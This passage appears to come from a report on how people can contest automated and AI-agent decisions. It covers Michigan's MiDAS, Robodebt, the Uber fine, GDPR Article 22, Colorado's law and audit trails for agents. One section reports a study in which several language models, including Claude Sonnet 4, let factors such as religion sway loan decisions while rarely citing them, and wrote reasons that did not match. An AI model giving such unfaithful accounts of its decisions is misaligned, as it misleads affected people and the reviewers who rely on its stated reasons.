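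People who did read the notices learned little from them. Claimants received two documents with the same title and form number. One gave the reason for the supposed overpayment, such as leaving a job voluntarily. In the other, the agency accused the claimant of misleading it, without explaining why it thought the error was deliberate. Neither document mentioned that claimants with a good reason could appeal late. The agency had also redesigned its questionnaire and removed the warning that failure to answer would lead to a fraud finding.

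Appealing was also slow and inconvenient. More than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge in April 2015. Deb Fragel, who helped claimants with their cases, told FOX 17 that people took time off work for hearings and then had their cases dismissed when they arrived. In the Netherlands, the 2024 committee recommended widening access to legal aid, which suggests that the cost of a lawyer had kept some parents from challenging the tax office.

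Grant Bauserman's case shows that a prompt objection did not always stop collection. In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910, although he had been entitled to his benefits. He objected online in time, and the hearing office sent his case back to the agency. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before properly considering his objection. He sued that September, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings void.

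### Which faults came from the software?

An ordinary software fault may have caused some of the trouble in Michigan. Government Technology reported signs that MiDAS had problems with data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe, which officials would neither confirm nor deny. But most of the harm in the four cases came from programs that did what managers wanted.

In Michigan, the agency wrote the rules that treated a failure to respond as fraud, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded them. Australian officials chose income averaging despite the legal warning. TransUnion decided to sell an alert based on names alone. The Dutch tax office's risk selection affected which families it investigated, but officials could have applied its policy of demanding the whole allowance back using paper files.

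Automation made these policies more dangerous because it removed staff who might have hesitated. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the Michigan agency to reverse a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination". That reluctance had probably protected innocent people. CSG also proposed that an examiner check each decision MiDAS recommended, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The agency went further and let MiDAS decide many cases alone.

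Involving a person only partly fixed the problem. The agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that involved an investigator, about half the reversal rate for findings the computer made alone. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the investigators helped. Staff who made fraud findings used the same rules as MiDAS, and a person required to treat a failure to respond as fraud will make the same mistake as the software.

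### What finally stopped them

A company or public agency that keeps losing appeals can easily learn about its mistakes from those losses. Michigan's unemployment agency mostly ignored this information. Administrative law judges were among the first to warn about MiDAS, according to *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency*, a Detroit Free Press article based on official records. Agency managers complained about the judges to a senior official in the hearing system, who pressured the critical judges. One judge said he had been banned from hearing fraud cases.

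Warnings from inside the agency also failed at first. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency's director turned off automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Even then, she disputed the U.S. Department of Labor's view that federal rules prohibited automatic findings. Michigan has since outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified.

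It also took more than ordinary appeals to end the other schemes or bring them under serious scrutiny. Australia's scheme stopped around the time of a Federal Court challenge, and litigation continued until a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million in June 2026, as The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports. Parliamentary inquiries exposed the Dutch practices. HMRC began restoring Child Benefit within months, much faster than the older schemes' operators corrected their errors, but it too acted under public pressure.

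Several of the Robodebt commission's recommendations aim to stop officials from ignoring tribunal rulings again, and the Australian Government has accepted all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* also addresses how agencies should learn from the cases they lose. Learning from the Robodebt rulings would have required someone to notice that hundreds of them concerned the same calculation, and to have the authority to suspend every debt based on it.

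## What rights to contest an automated decision exist in law?

The people affected by Robodebt and MiDAS had to rely on ordinary appeals, which governments had designed for decisions made by officials. Some laws specifically address automated decisions. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018.

### What Article 22 covers

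Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and that have a legal effect on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Ending a benefit has a legal effect. Blocking someone from the app they earn a living through may not, but it is similarly significant. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban, so an operator can break it even if nobody objects.

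The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the operator must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law might authorise.

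The marketplace seller in the earlier example would seem to qualify, since an agent alone made the decision that cut off their income. The marketplace would probably argue that it must remove counterfeiters at once to honour its contracts with honest sellers and buyers. European regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly and would ask whether an employee could have reviewed the case first. Even if the marketplace won that argument, it would have to provide human intervention and let the seller contest the decision. It would normally have one month to respond to the seller's request, or up to three if the matter was complex.

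The GDPR protects only human beings, so if a small seller trades through a limited company, the company has no rights under Article 22.

Article 22 also barely defines the right to contest. It does not specify who hears the challenge, what evidence they must consider or whether the suspension is lifted in the meantime. The *Kadi* judgments settled some of these questions for sanctions, but no comparable ruling has settled them for Article 22.

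### When a score is the decision

Many operators act on scores they buy from another company, so it can be unclear who made the decision. The Court of Justice ruled on this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her an outline but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

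The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer the loan applicant. SCHUFA would have said that it had not made a decision, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

This reasoning could matter a great deal for AI agents, which often pass their conclusions on. The marketplace's agent sent a fraud marker to the payment company. If the payment company closes accounts largely because of such markers, the marker is probably a decision itself, and the seller could contest it with the marketplace. But the seller would first have to find out that the marker existed and how heavily the payment company relied on it.

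In February 2025, the court ruled on what explanation people are owed, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that this means an intelligible account of how the agency actually used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

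The court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is useful for recourse, but less useful for contesting a decision. A seller who learns that a different warehouse address would have avoided the suspension knows which fact is in dispute, but still doesn't know why the agent treated the address as evidence of counterfeiting.

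### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts it flagged for suspected fraud. The software also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, permanently if the low ratings persisted. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, nobody at Uber took part in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions.

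Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that Uber's systems had flagged some drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Both kinds of fraud depend on the driver's intent, and a closed road or a sick passenger could produce the same data.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total either. According to The Next Web's *Uber is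 fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, neither side had released the full decision when the fine became public, so outsiders could not check who was right.

The authority accepts that Uber has stopped the violations. The fine may still be overturned. PPC Land, a trade news site, cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled by courts or were still being challenged.

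### Six years from complaint to fine

The French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the CNIL in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The case went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there, and the Dutch authority began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The complaint led to a €10 million fine in 2023 for giving drivers poor information and a €290 million fine in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. The automated deactivations, which had cost the drivers their income, came last, about five years after the investigation began.

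A hypothetical driver who normally earned €600 a week through Uber's app would have lost €1,800 if its software had suspended him for three weeks in 2019. The fine would not repay him, because it goes to the Dutch state. The GDPR entitles people to compensation, but he would have to claim it from Uber, in court if necessary. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, whose group PersonalData.io helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action.

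If the driver waited for the regulator before suing, his compensation claim may have expired by now, unless something paused the time limit. The GDPR leaves time limits for these claims to national law, and in France the general limit is five years from when the person knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. He may also have trouble proving why he took a particular detour seven years ago.

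Drivers who went to court themselves got an answer sooner, though they still waited about two and a half years. Several drivers, supported by a British drivers' union, sued Uber in Amsterdam in 2020 for permanently deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud. They lost at first because the court accepted that Uber employees had made the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the decisions were automated because the employees' role had been little more than symbolic.

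A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive, suits these drivers much better. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

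Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which operators may use them. PPC Land notes that the proposed text would let an operator automate a decision under a contract even if a human could have made it. The marketplace could then argue far more easily that automation was necessary.

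### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. A person can demand a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies whenever an operator bases a decision on the system's output, even if an employee took the final step.

However, Article 86 does not give anyone a right to human review or a new decision. It also covers only systems that the Act lists as high-risk, for uses such as hiring and managing workers, deciding on public benefits, assessing credit, policing and border control. A benefit claimant or an Uber driver would probably qualify, but the marketplace seller probably would not. The entry on credit assessment also excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

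Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems, and the main duties attached to them, until as late as December 2027. The proposal did not move Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But the right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it is hard to use before the rules defining them are in force, and operators could argue for refusing requests until then.

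### Britain's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. Operators can now generally let software make significant decisions alone, though stricter conditions remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about any significant decision made this way and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

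The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". In HMRC's Child Benefit rollout, which took place before the change, temporary workers suspended payments after a travel match had passed a few basic checks. If those checks amounted to meaningful involvement, the new safeguards would not apply to a similar rollout today, although claimants would still have their ordinary benefit appeals.

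### Colorado's law and the rules still to come

Colorado's governor signed a law on automated decisions in May 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader 2024 AI act that never took effect. The law covers education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The software only has to "materially influence" a decision in one of these areas, so an operator cannot avoid the law by having an employee sign off.

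Under Colorado's new framework, after a decision goes against someone, the operator has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the software played. The person can then ask the operator to correct factual errors in their data and request a meaningful human review. The operator must grant the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. That phrase could weaken the right where people need it most, because a company that makes a million small decisions can say that reviewing them would cost more than they are worth.

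The state attorney general has been writing rules to fill in the details. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would not allow an operator to explain a decision simply by citing its "internal standards or policies". An operator that relied on a risk score would have to disclose the score and the data behind it.

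MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the draft would require the operator to acknowledge a request for human review within 10 days, finish the review within 45 and, where possible, suspend the penalty in the meantime. The reviewer should be independent if feasible and could not use the automated tool in the review. The draft would also reverse the presumption about commercial reasonableness for severe and irreversible denials of basic needs. Together these rules would give people considerably stronger rights than Article 22 of the GDPR does.

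The rules for Colorado's automated decision-making law were not final when the attorney general's office held its hearing on 26 October, though it had issued a revised draft earlier that month. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least another 12 months to comply and for penalties without a warning to be limited to systemic or uncorrected violations. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. In May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the law, but in late November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

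### Rules that governments write for themselves

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019. A department must rate each system on one of four levels, according to how much harm it could do. The department must tell people beforehand that it will use automation and explain the decision afterwards. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The department must also tell people how they can challenge the result through whatever appeals already exist, but the directive creates no new ones.

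In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave US federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. One practice is to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The minimum practices do not include telling people that AI was involved, and people rarely appeal against something they don't know about. Agencies can also waive the practices for particular uses, and the memorandum creates no right that people can enforce in court.

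| Law and status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Deadline | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, in force | Individuals facing significant decisions made solely by software | That software decides | The logic behind the result | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | One month to answer a request, up to three if complex | Data protection authorities and courts |
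| AI Act Article 86, original start date August 2026 | Individuals affected by decisions based on listed high-risk systems | Under a separate article | The AI's role and the decision's main elements | No | None | National AI regulators |
| UK Act of 2025, in force | Individuals facing significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Yes | Information about the decision | Yes | Usually one month | Data protection regulator and courts |
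| Colorado, from January 2027 | Individuals in seven areas of life, if software materially influences the decision | Before use and within 30 days of a bad outcome | The software's role, with more detail under the draft rules | If commercially reasonable | 45 days in the August draft | Attorney general only |
| Canada's directive, in force | People subject to federal administrative decisions | Before the decision | Explanation afterwards | A human decides at the two highest levels | Set by existing appeals | Treasury Board, with courts reviewing the decision |
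| US memorandum M-25-21, in force | People affected by federal agencies' high-impact AI | Not a minimum practice | Not a minimum practice | Where appropriate | None | Agencies and the White House budget office |

### The human signature

An operator that wants to avoid Article 22 can have an employee approve whatever the software proposes. If the marketplace's agent recommends suspensions and one employee approves 600 of them in an eight-hour day, the employee has an average of 48 seconds for each seller. If those approvals count as human involvement, none of the sellers has any rights under Article 22.

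European regulators have tried to close this gap with joint guidelines that warn operators not to fabricate human involvement. The guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Dutch authority took a similar position in draft guidance in 2025. The Amsterdam appeal ruling shows that courts may check whether the person who signed a decision was meaningfully involved in it. Under the *SCHUFA* judgment, the signature is irrelevant if the decisive step was a score from another company.

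California's regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, set three requirements for the reviewer, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee with 48 seconds probably couldn't do the analysis that the second requirement calls for.

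An agent makes even a good test harder to apply. The agent has chosen which evidence to collect and has written the summary, so a conscientious employee could spend ten minutes on the seller's file, agree with everything in it and never learn that the warehouse belongs to a storage firm. The employee would have passed all three parts of California's test, and the seller would be no better off. (Whether human reviewers catch such errors in practice is a separate question, on which there is experimental evidence.)

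People outside the company also cannot tell how an employee reached a decision. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's rules in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, proposed that operators record, at the time of the decision, what the human decision-maker considered. Such records would help under any of these laws. Without them, a seller who suspects that an employee approved an automated decision without really reviewing it has to persuade a regulator or a judge to investigate before learning whether Article 22 applies.

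Colorado's approach of covering any software that materially influences a decision seems better, because operators can't avoid it by adding a token human reviewer. But it also covers far more decisions, including many that people made carefully with some help from software. Lawmakers who choose such a broad scope may feel they must limit the right itself, as Colorado did with the words "commercially reasonable".

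### The decisions these laws leave out

These laws do not cover many of the most serious enforcement decisions. The GDPR does not apply to national security or to police work against crime, and it allows governments to restrict people's rights under Article 22 for purposes that include public security and taxation. A separate EU directive covers the police. It bans solely automated decisions with serious adverse effects unless they are authorised by a law that provides at least for human intervention. A chance to challenge the decision is mentioned only in the directive's preamble, which is not binding by itself. In the UK, police can skip the usual safeguards where these would, for example, obstruct an investigation or endanger national security, as long as a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

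As introduced, Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) excluded much of what private companies do against suspected wrongdoers. It did not cover technologies used for fraud prevention, sanctions compliance, content moderation, or controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. Its definition of employment required an actual or potential employer-employee relationship, which would leave out drivers who work as independent contractors. Under that text, someone whose bank closed their account because software flagged them for suspected terrorist financing would have had no right to review, though someone whose account was closed over a low balance might have. Legislators amended the bill before passing it, so the final wording may differ.

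There are reasons for such exclusions. A bank that explains which transfers looked suspicious teaches money launderers what to avoid, and police who give notice of an investigation may lose the evidence. But these reasons justify delay or partial secrecy, both of which the *Kadi* judgments allowed, more easily than they justify having no review.

In June 2022 the Court of Justice limited how European police can screen airline passengers, in a case brought by the Belgian group Ligue des droits humains. Police compare passengers' details with databases and preset criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court required a person to check every match individually before the authorities act against the passenger. It also ruled out self-learning AI that could change the criteria without human involvement, partly because it might be impossible to explain why such a system had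 picked someone out. That person would then have no effective remedy in court. The court was interpreting one directive on passenger data, but its reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent that chooses its own evidence.

From July 2027, a new EU regulation will also require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses AI or another automated process to refuse or end a customer relationship over suspected money laundering. Customers will be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity to the authorities. Many of the closures that customers find hardest to understand presumably result from such reports.

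### A right without a tribunal

Even people these laws clearly cover must usually first ask the operator to reconsider. This is sensible for simple mistakes, since a company can correct a wrong address faster than a court can. It is much less likely to help when the dispute is about the operator's own policy. For example, a reviewer at Michigan's unemployment agency could have checked whether a claimant had missed the deadline, but not whether failing to respond proved fraud.

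The GDPR and the UK law let people take the dispute to a regulator or a court. But few people sue over a three-week suspension, and regulators choose their cases. Many people also don't know that they have the right to ask for a human to step in (almost 40% of respondents in a survey by the Dutch authority, according to PPC Land).

Colorado's law offers no such second step, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, according to ArentFox Schiff, but until 2030 the attorney general must usually first give the operator 60 days to fix the problem, if a fix is possible. Crenshaw also quotes the office as saying it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". A person whose operator refuses a review, or conducts a worthless one, can complain to the attorney general, but the office may not act. The new law gives that person no right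 to sue, though they may still be able to sue under older laws, for example if the decision was discriminatory.

A regulator has one advantage over a tribunal that hears individual appeals, because it can examine a whole practice. Each tribunal ruling against Robodebt settled only one debt. The Dutch authority examined Uber's practice, and Uber has changed it. The drivers would have needed both a regulator to stop the practice and a tribunal that could restore their accounts and order Uber to pay for the lost weeks.

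## What must people be told before they can contest a decision?

Someone contesting a single decision usually has only the information the operator gives them, whereas a regulator can demand the operator's files. An operator can disclose that it has made a decision, which rule it applied, which facts it relied on, and what evidence it has for those facts. These disclosures help to find different mistakes, though people often group them together as "reasons" or "an explanation".

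### Which errors each disclosure exposes

Suppose the marketplace in the earlier example bans accounts "under common control" with a known counterfeiter, and its agent suspended the seller under that rule. If the marketplace only notifies the seller of the suspension, the seller learns that there is a decision to appeal but not what might be wrong with it. If the notice also states the rule, the seller can object to the rule or reply that they control no other account, but they still don't know why the agent linked them to the counterfeiter.

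Once the marketplace discloses the warehouse match, the seller can point out that sharing a storage firm is not the same as common control. The counterfeit complaints are harder to answer. The seller can do little except deny selling counterfeits if told only that eleven buyers complained, but on reading the complaints may notice that several describe a handbag they never stocked.

| Error | How it might have happened | What the seller needs to know |
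|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | The agent mixed up the seller with a firm of a similar name | The facts, such as an address the seller never used |
| False fact | A rival's fake buyers reported counterfeits | The facts to deny it, and usually the evidence to disprove it |
| Misread rule | The agent treated a shared warehouse as common control | The rule and the facts together |
| Unfair rule | The marketplace bans everyone who uses a warehouse that a counterfeiter has used | The rule, and sometimes figures about other sellers |

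Reading a rule can show that it is unfair, but may not show its effects. The Dutch tax office checked some parents more often than others, and those parents could not have discovered this from their own files.

Operators often cite only a rule, because this takes little effort. Knowing just the rule mainly helps someone who wants to argue that it is unfair, but most of the mistakes that the operator's reviewers could easily correct are in the facts and the evidence.

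### What would prove a decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues define a wrong decision in two ways. In the seller's case, let y be 1 if the seller is a counterfeiter and 0 if not, and let p(x) be the true probability that y is 1 for someone with the seller's characteristics, x. The marketplace's rule is to suspend people when p(x) exceeds a threshold, τ. It doesn't know p(x), so it uses a model's estimate, p̂. It also relies on the characteristics it has recorded, x̃, and may have recorded some of them wrongly. It therefore suspends the seller if p̂(x̃) > τ.

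The decision is *normatively contestable* if it doesn't match y, meaning here that the seller is innocent. It is *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the decision the marketplace would have reached with the true probability and the correct characteristics. With a threshold of 95%, an innocent seller whose true probability is 97% has a normatively contestable suspension but not an epistemically contestable one, because the marketplace made no mistake by its own standard. If the 97% instead came from a wrong address, and the correct one would have given 40%, the suspension is contestable in both senses.

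The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should lead an operator to reverse a decision. The simplest is an error in the record that, if corrected, would change the result. To find such an error, people need to see the data about themselves and rerun the model with corrected values. If the operator objects that the model might be wrong about the corrected values too, it casts doubt on its own model.

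Another kind is overruling evidence, a relevant fact that the model didn't use. The storage firm's letter is an example, because the address in the seller's file is correct but the letter changes what it implies. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if an operator predicts as well as the available information allows, considering more evidence can never increase the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, few operators have a model that can weigh an unexpected letter, so the person has to argue that it matters. An agent could at least read the letter, which a fixed scoring model can't, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent would weigh it properly.

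The third kind is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the marketplace trains ten such models, and seven would suspend the seller while three would not. If suspension is correct, three models are wrong, and otherwise seven are. A model picked at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this seller.

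That calculation assumes that the recorded facts are correct. Ten models given the same false address may all agree. It is also harder to apply to agents. If a marketplace ran its agent ten times on one file, each run might collect different evidence, and all ten might share a weakness of the underlying model.

These definitions take the operator's standards as given. Someone who thinks a 95% threshold is too low, or that warehouse addresses should never count, has an ethical objection, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. They also assume the operator wants to follow its own standards, and acknowledge that many real disputes are more adversarial.

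### When "if your income had been higher" reveals nothing

The usual way to explain a model's decision to the person affected is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have produced a different result. Huang and Grote show how this can fail. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her that a ratio below 40% (an invented figure) would have got her the loan, she can work out that her real ratio is already lower and spot the mistake. But it may be equally true that a larger deposit would have got her the loan. If the bank tells her that instead, she learns nothing about the error and may spend two years saving.

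In this case the model responded correctly to a false record, so asking how it would respond to different inputs is an inefficient way to find the error. Huang and Grote suggest that the bank instead show Aisha her record and ask whether it is right.

A counterfactual is more useful when the complaint is about which factors the model used. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder who was turned down for low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. If he learns that a better test score would have got him an interview, he has the beginnings of a discrimination claim. He would still have to show that his condition lowered the score and that it had no bearing on the work.

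But somebody has to choose which counterfactuals to give him, and an operator that chooses them can leave out the embarrassing ones. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, the operator would have to test changes to every combination of characteristics as well as to each one separately. Counting the single changes, that makes seven possibilities for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

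Huang and Grote would let people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system. The operator would have to limit the number of questions, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Changing one fact may also lead an agent to look for different evidence, so its answer might come from a quite different investigation than the one behind the original decision.

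Even a suspicious counterfactual doesn't prove that the person's own decision was wrong. Suppose the seller learns that an almost identical seller, with one refund fewer, kept their account. If sellers this similar should get the same decision, at least one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the other seller's. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *somewhere contestability*, because the error is somewhere near the person's case but not necessarily in it. They reach a similar conclusion about two other popular methods. LIME estimates which way each factor pushed the result, and Anchors looks for a set of facts that was enough to settle it. An applicant may learn from LIME that asking for a bigger loan would have raised their chances, which is odd, but the refusal may still have been correct.

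The near-identical seller might still meet the lower of Huang and Grote's two standards, the one for triggering a review. The two papers are compatible, since a clue can justify reviewing a case without being enough to decide it.

### What an agent's operator has to keep

A reviewer can repeat a fixed calculation years later if the figures survive, but an agent's investigation is much harder to reconstruct because web pages change and operators replace models. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that if nobody recorded at the time where an agent's information came from, an auditor can only guess which record caused an action.

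For the seller's appeal, the marketplace would need to have kept at least the following.

| Record | In the seller's case | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The fraud score, complaints and shipping records as they stood that day | Whether the data were right and concerned the right person |
| Sources consulted | Every search the agent made, with copies of the pages it opened | Whether it misread or missed something, such as the storage firm's website |
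| Actions taken | The suspension, the £9,000 held back and the marker sent to the payment company | What the marketplace has to undo and whom it has to tell |
| Versions | The model, its instructions and tools, and the policy in force | Whether a second run would test the same system |
| Stated reasons | The agent's two paragraphs, with the time it wrote them | Whether the evidence supports them |

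Some of these records deserve more trust than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a record can connect a piece of information to a decision. The software around the agent can log that the agent opened a page, which anyone can verify from the log. A person or another model can infer afterwards that the page affected the decision, for example by running the agent again without it. Or the agent can say it relied on the page, which is the weakest evidence because models sometimes cite sources that don't support what they have written.

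The paper also distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. If the agent's memory contained a false note that the seller had a previous ban, the note could have caused the suspension without justifying it. A log of everything the agent read would include the note, but someone would still have to check whether it was true.

The marketplace keeps the records and also has an interest in winning the appeal, so the seller needs some assurance that nobody has edited them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a chronological, tamper-evident record that also names the people who approved the system and any exceptions they granted. One way to make a log tamper-evident is to include in each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. Wang and colleagues,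 whose survey isn't exhaustive, found no such protection in the descriptions of the systems they reviewed. Even a tamper-evident log would not reveal what the operator never recorded.

A reviewer should see all of this, but the seller shouldn't necessarily, because the file contains other people's data, including details of the two closed accounts. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that reviewers need guaranteed access to the information required for a proper second look, including material about the model if the decision depended on it.

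### Why a reviewer has to test the evidence

The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biases in the Blind Spot* with seven language models released in 2025. They asked the models to decide on job, loan and university applications and to write out their reasoning. For each factor, they made two versions of an application, meant to differ only in that factor, and counted how often the decision changed. They then checked whether the models had cited the factor as a reason.

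All seven models responded to factors that they rarely or never cited. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it refused one applicant on the grounds of a worrying debt-to-income ratio and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Anyone who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it convincing.

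The effects were small, at most about six percentage points. Another model wrote the altered applications, and it may have changed more in some of them than the researchers intended. The tests also involved single decisions on tidy forms, not agents gathering evidence. But a longer investigation gives an agent more material for a plausible justification, so there is little reason to assume the reasons it gives are more reliable.

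A reviewer should therefore treat the agent's two paragraphs about the seller as a claim, and check whether the evidence in the file shows common control. If it doesn't, the suspension should end, whatever caused it. This also means the seller doesn't have to prove what went on inside the model, which would be nearly impossible from one file.

This approach can miss a hidden bias that affects only borderline cases. If the agent is slightly quicker to suspend sellers with foreign names, the evidence against each of them may still look adequate. Finding that kind of bias requires running tests like those of Arcuschin and colleagues over many cases, and only the operator or a regulator is likely to have the access needed to do that.

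### When disclosure does harm

Operators have two serious reasons to withhold information. It can help people evade detection, and it can expose whoever supplied it.

If the marketplace announced that it compares warehouse addresses, counterfeiters would rent separate warehouses. Huang and Grote add that people who are already well off are often best placed to exploit knowledge of how a model works. But these are better reasons to hide the full list of warning signs and thresholds than to hide the particular fact behind a suspension. A real counterfeiter already knows where the goods are, and would learn only that the marketplace had noticed the address. They already know from the suspension that it noticed something.

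Sources can be harder to protect. The marketplace can remove buyers' names from their complaints, although a seller may recognise the order. In a terrorism case, the allegation alone can identify the informant. If only three people attended a meeting, a suspect who learns that the government knows about it can probably work out who talked.

Under both the *Kadi* judgments and the UN Ombudsperson process, a neutral person can see secret material and, where possible, pass on a summary to the affected person. British and American courts have specified in more detail what that person must still be told.

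### Special advocates and the gist of a case

In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had not properly reviewed the detention of a man it wanted to deport on national security grounds. Parliament responded in 1997 by creating a special commission for such cases and the role of special advocate.

The government divides its case into open material, which the person and their own lawyers can read, and closed material, which they can't. In the closed part of the hearing, a security-cleared special advocate argues for moving some of the closed material into the open part and challenges the rest. The advocate can talk freely to the person before reading the closed material, but afterwards generally needs the court's permission to communicate with them about the case.

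An advocate who can't ask the person about an allegation may not know how to answer it. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial after the September 11 attacks. It held that a special advocate could make up for a lot of secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. Lawyers call this minimum information the gist.

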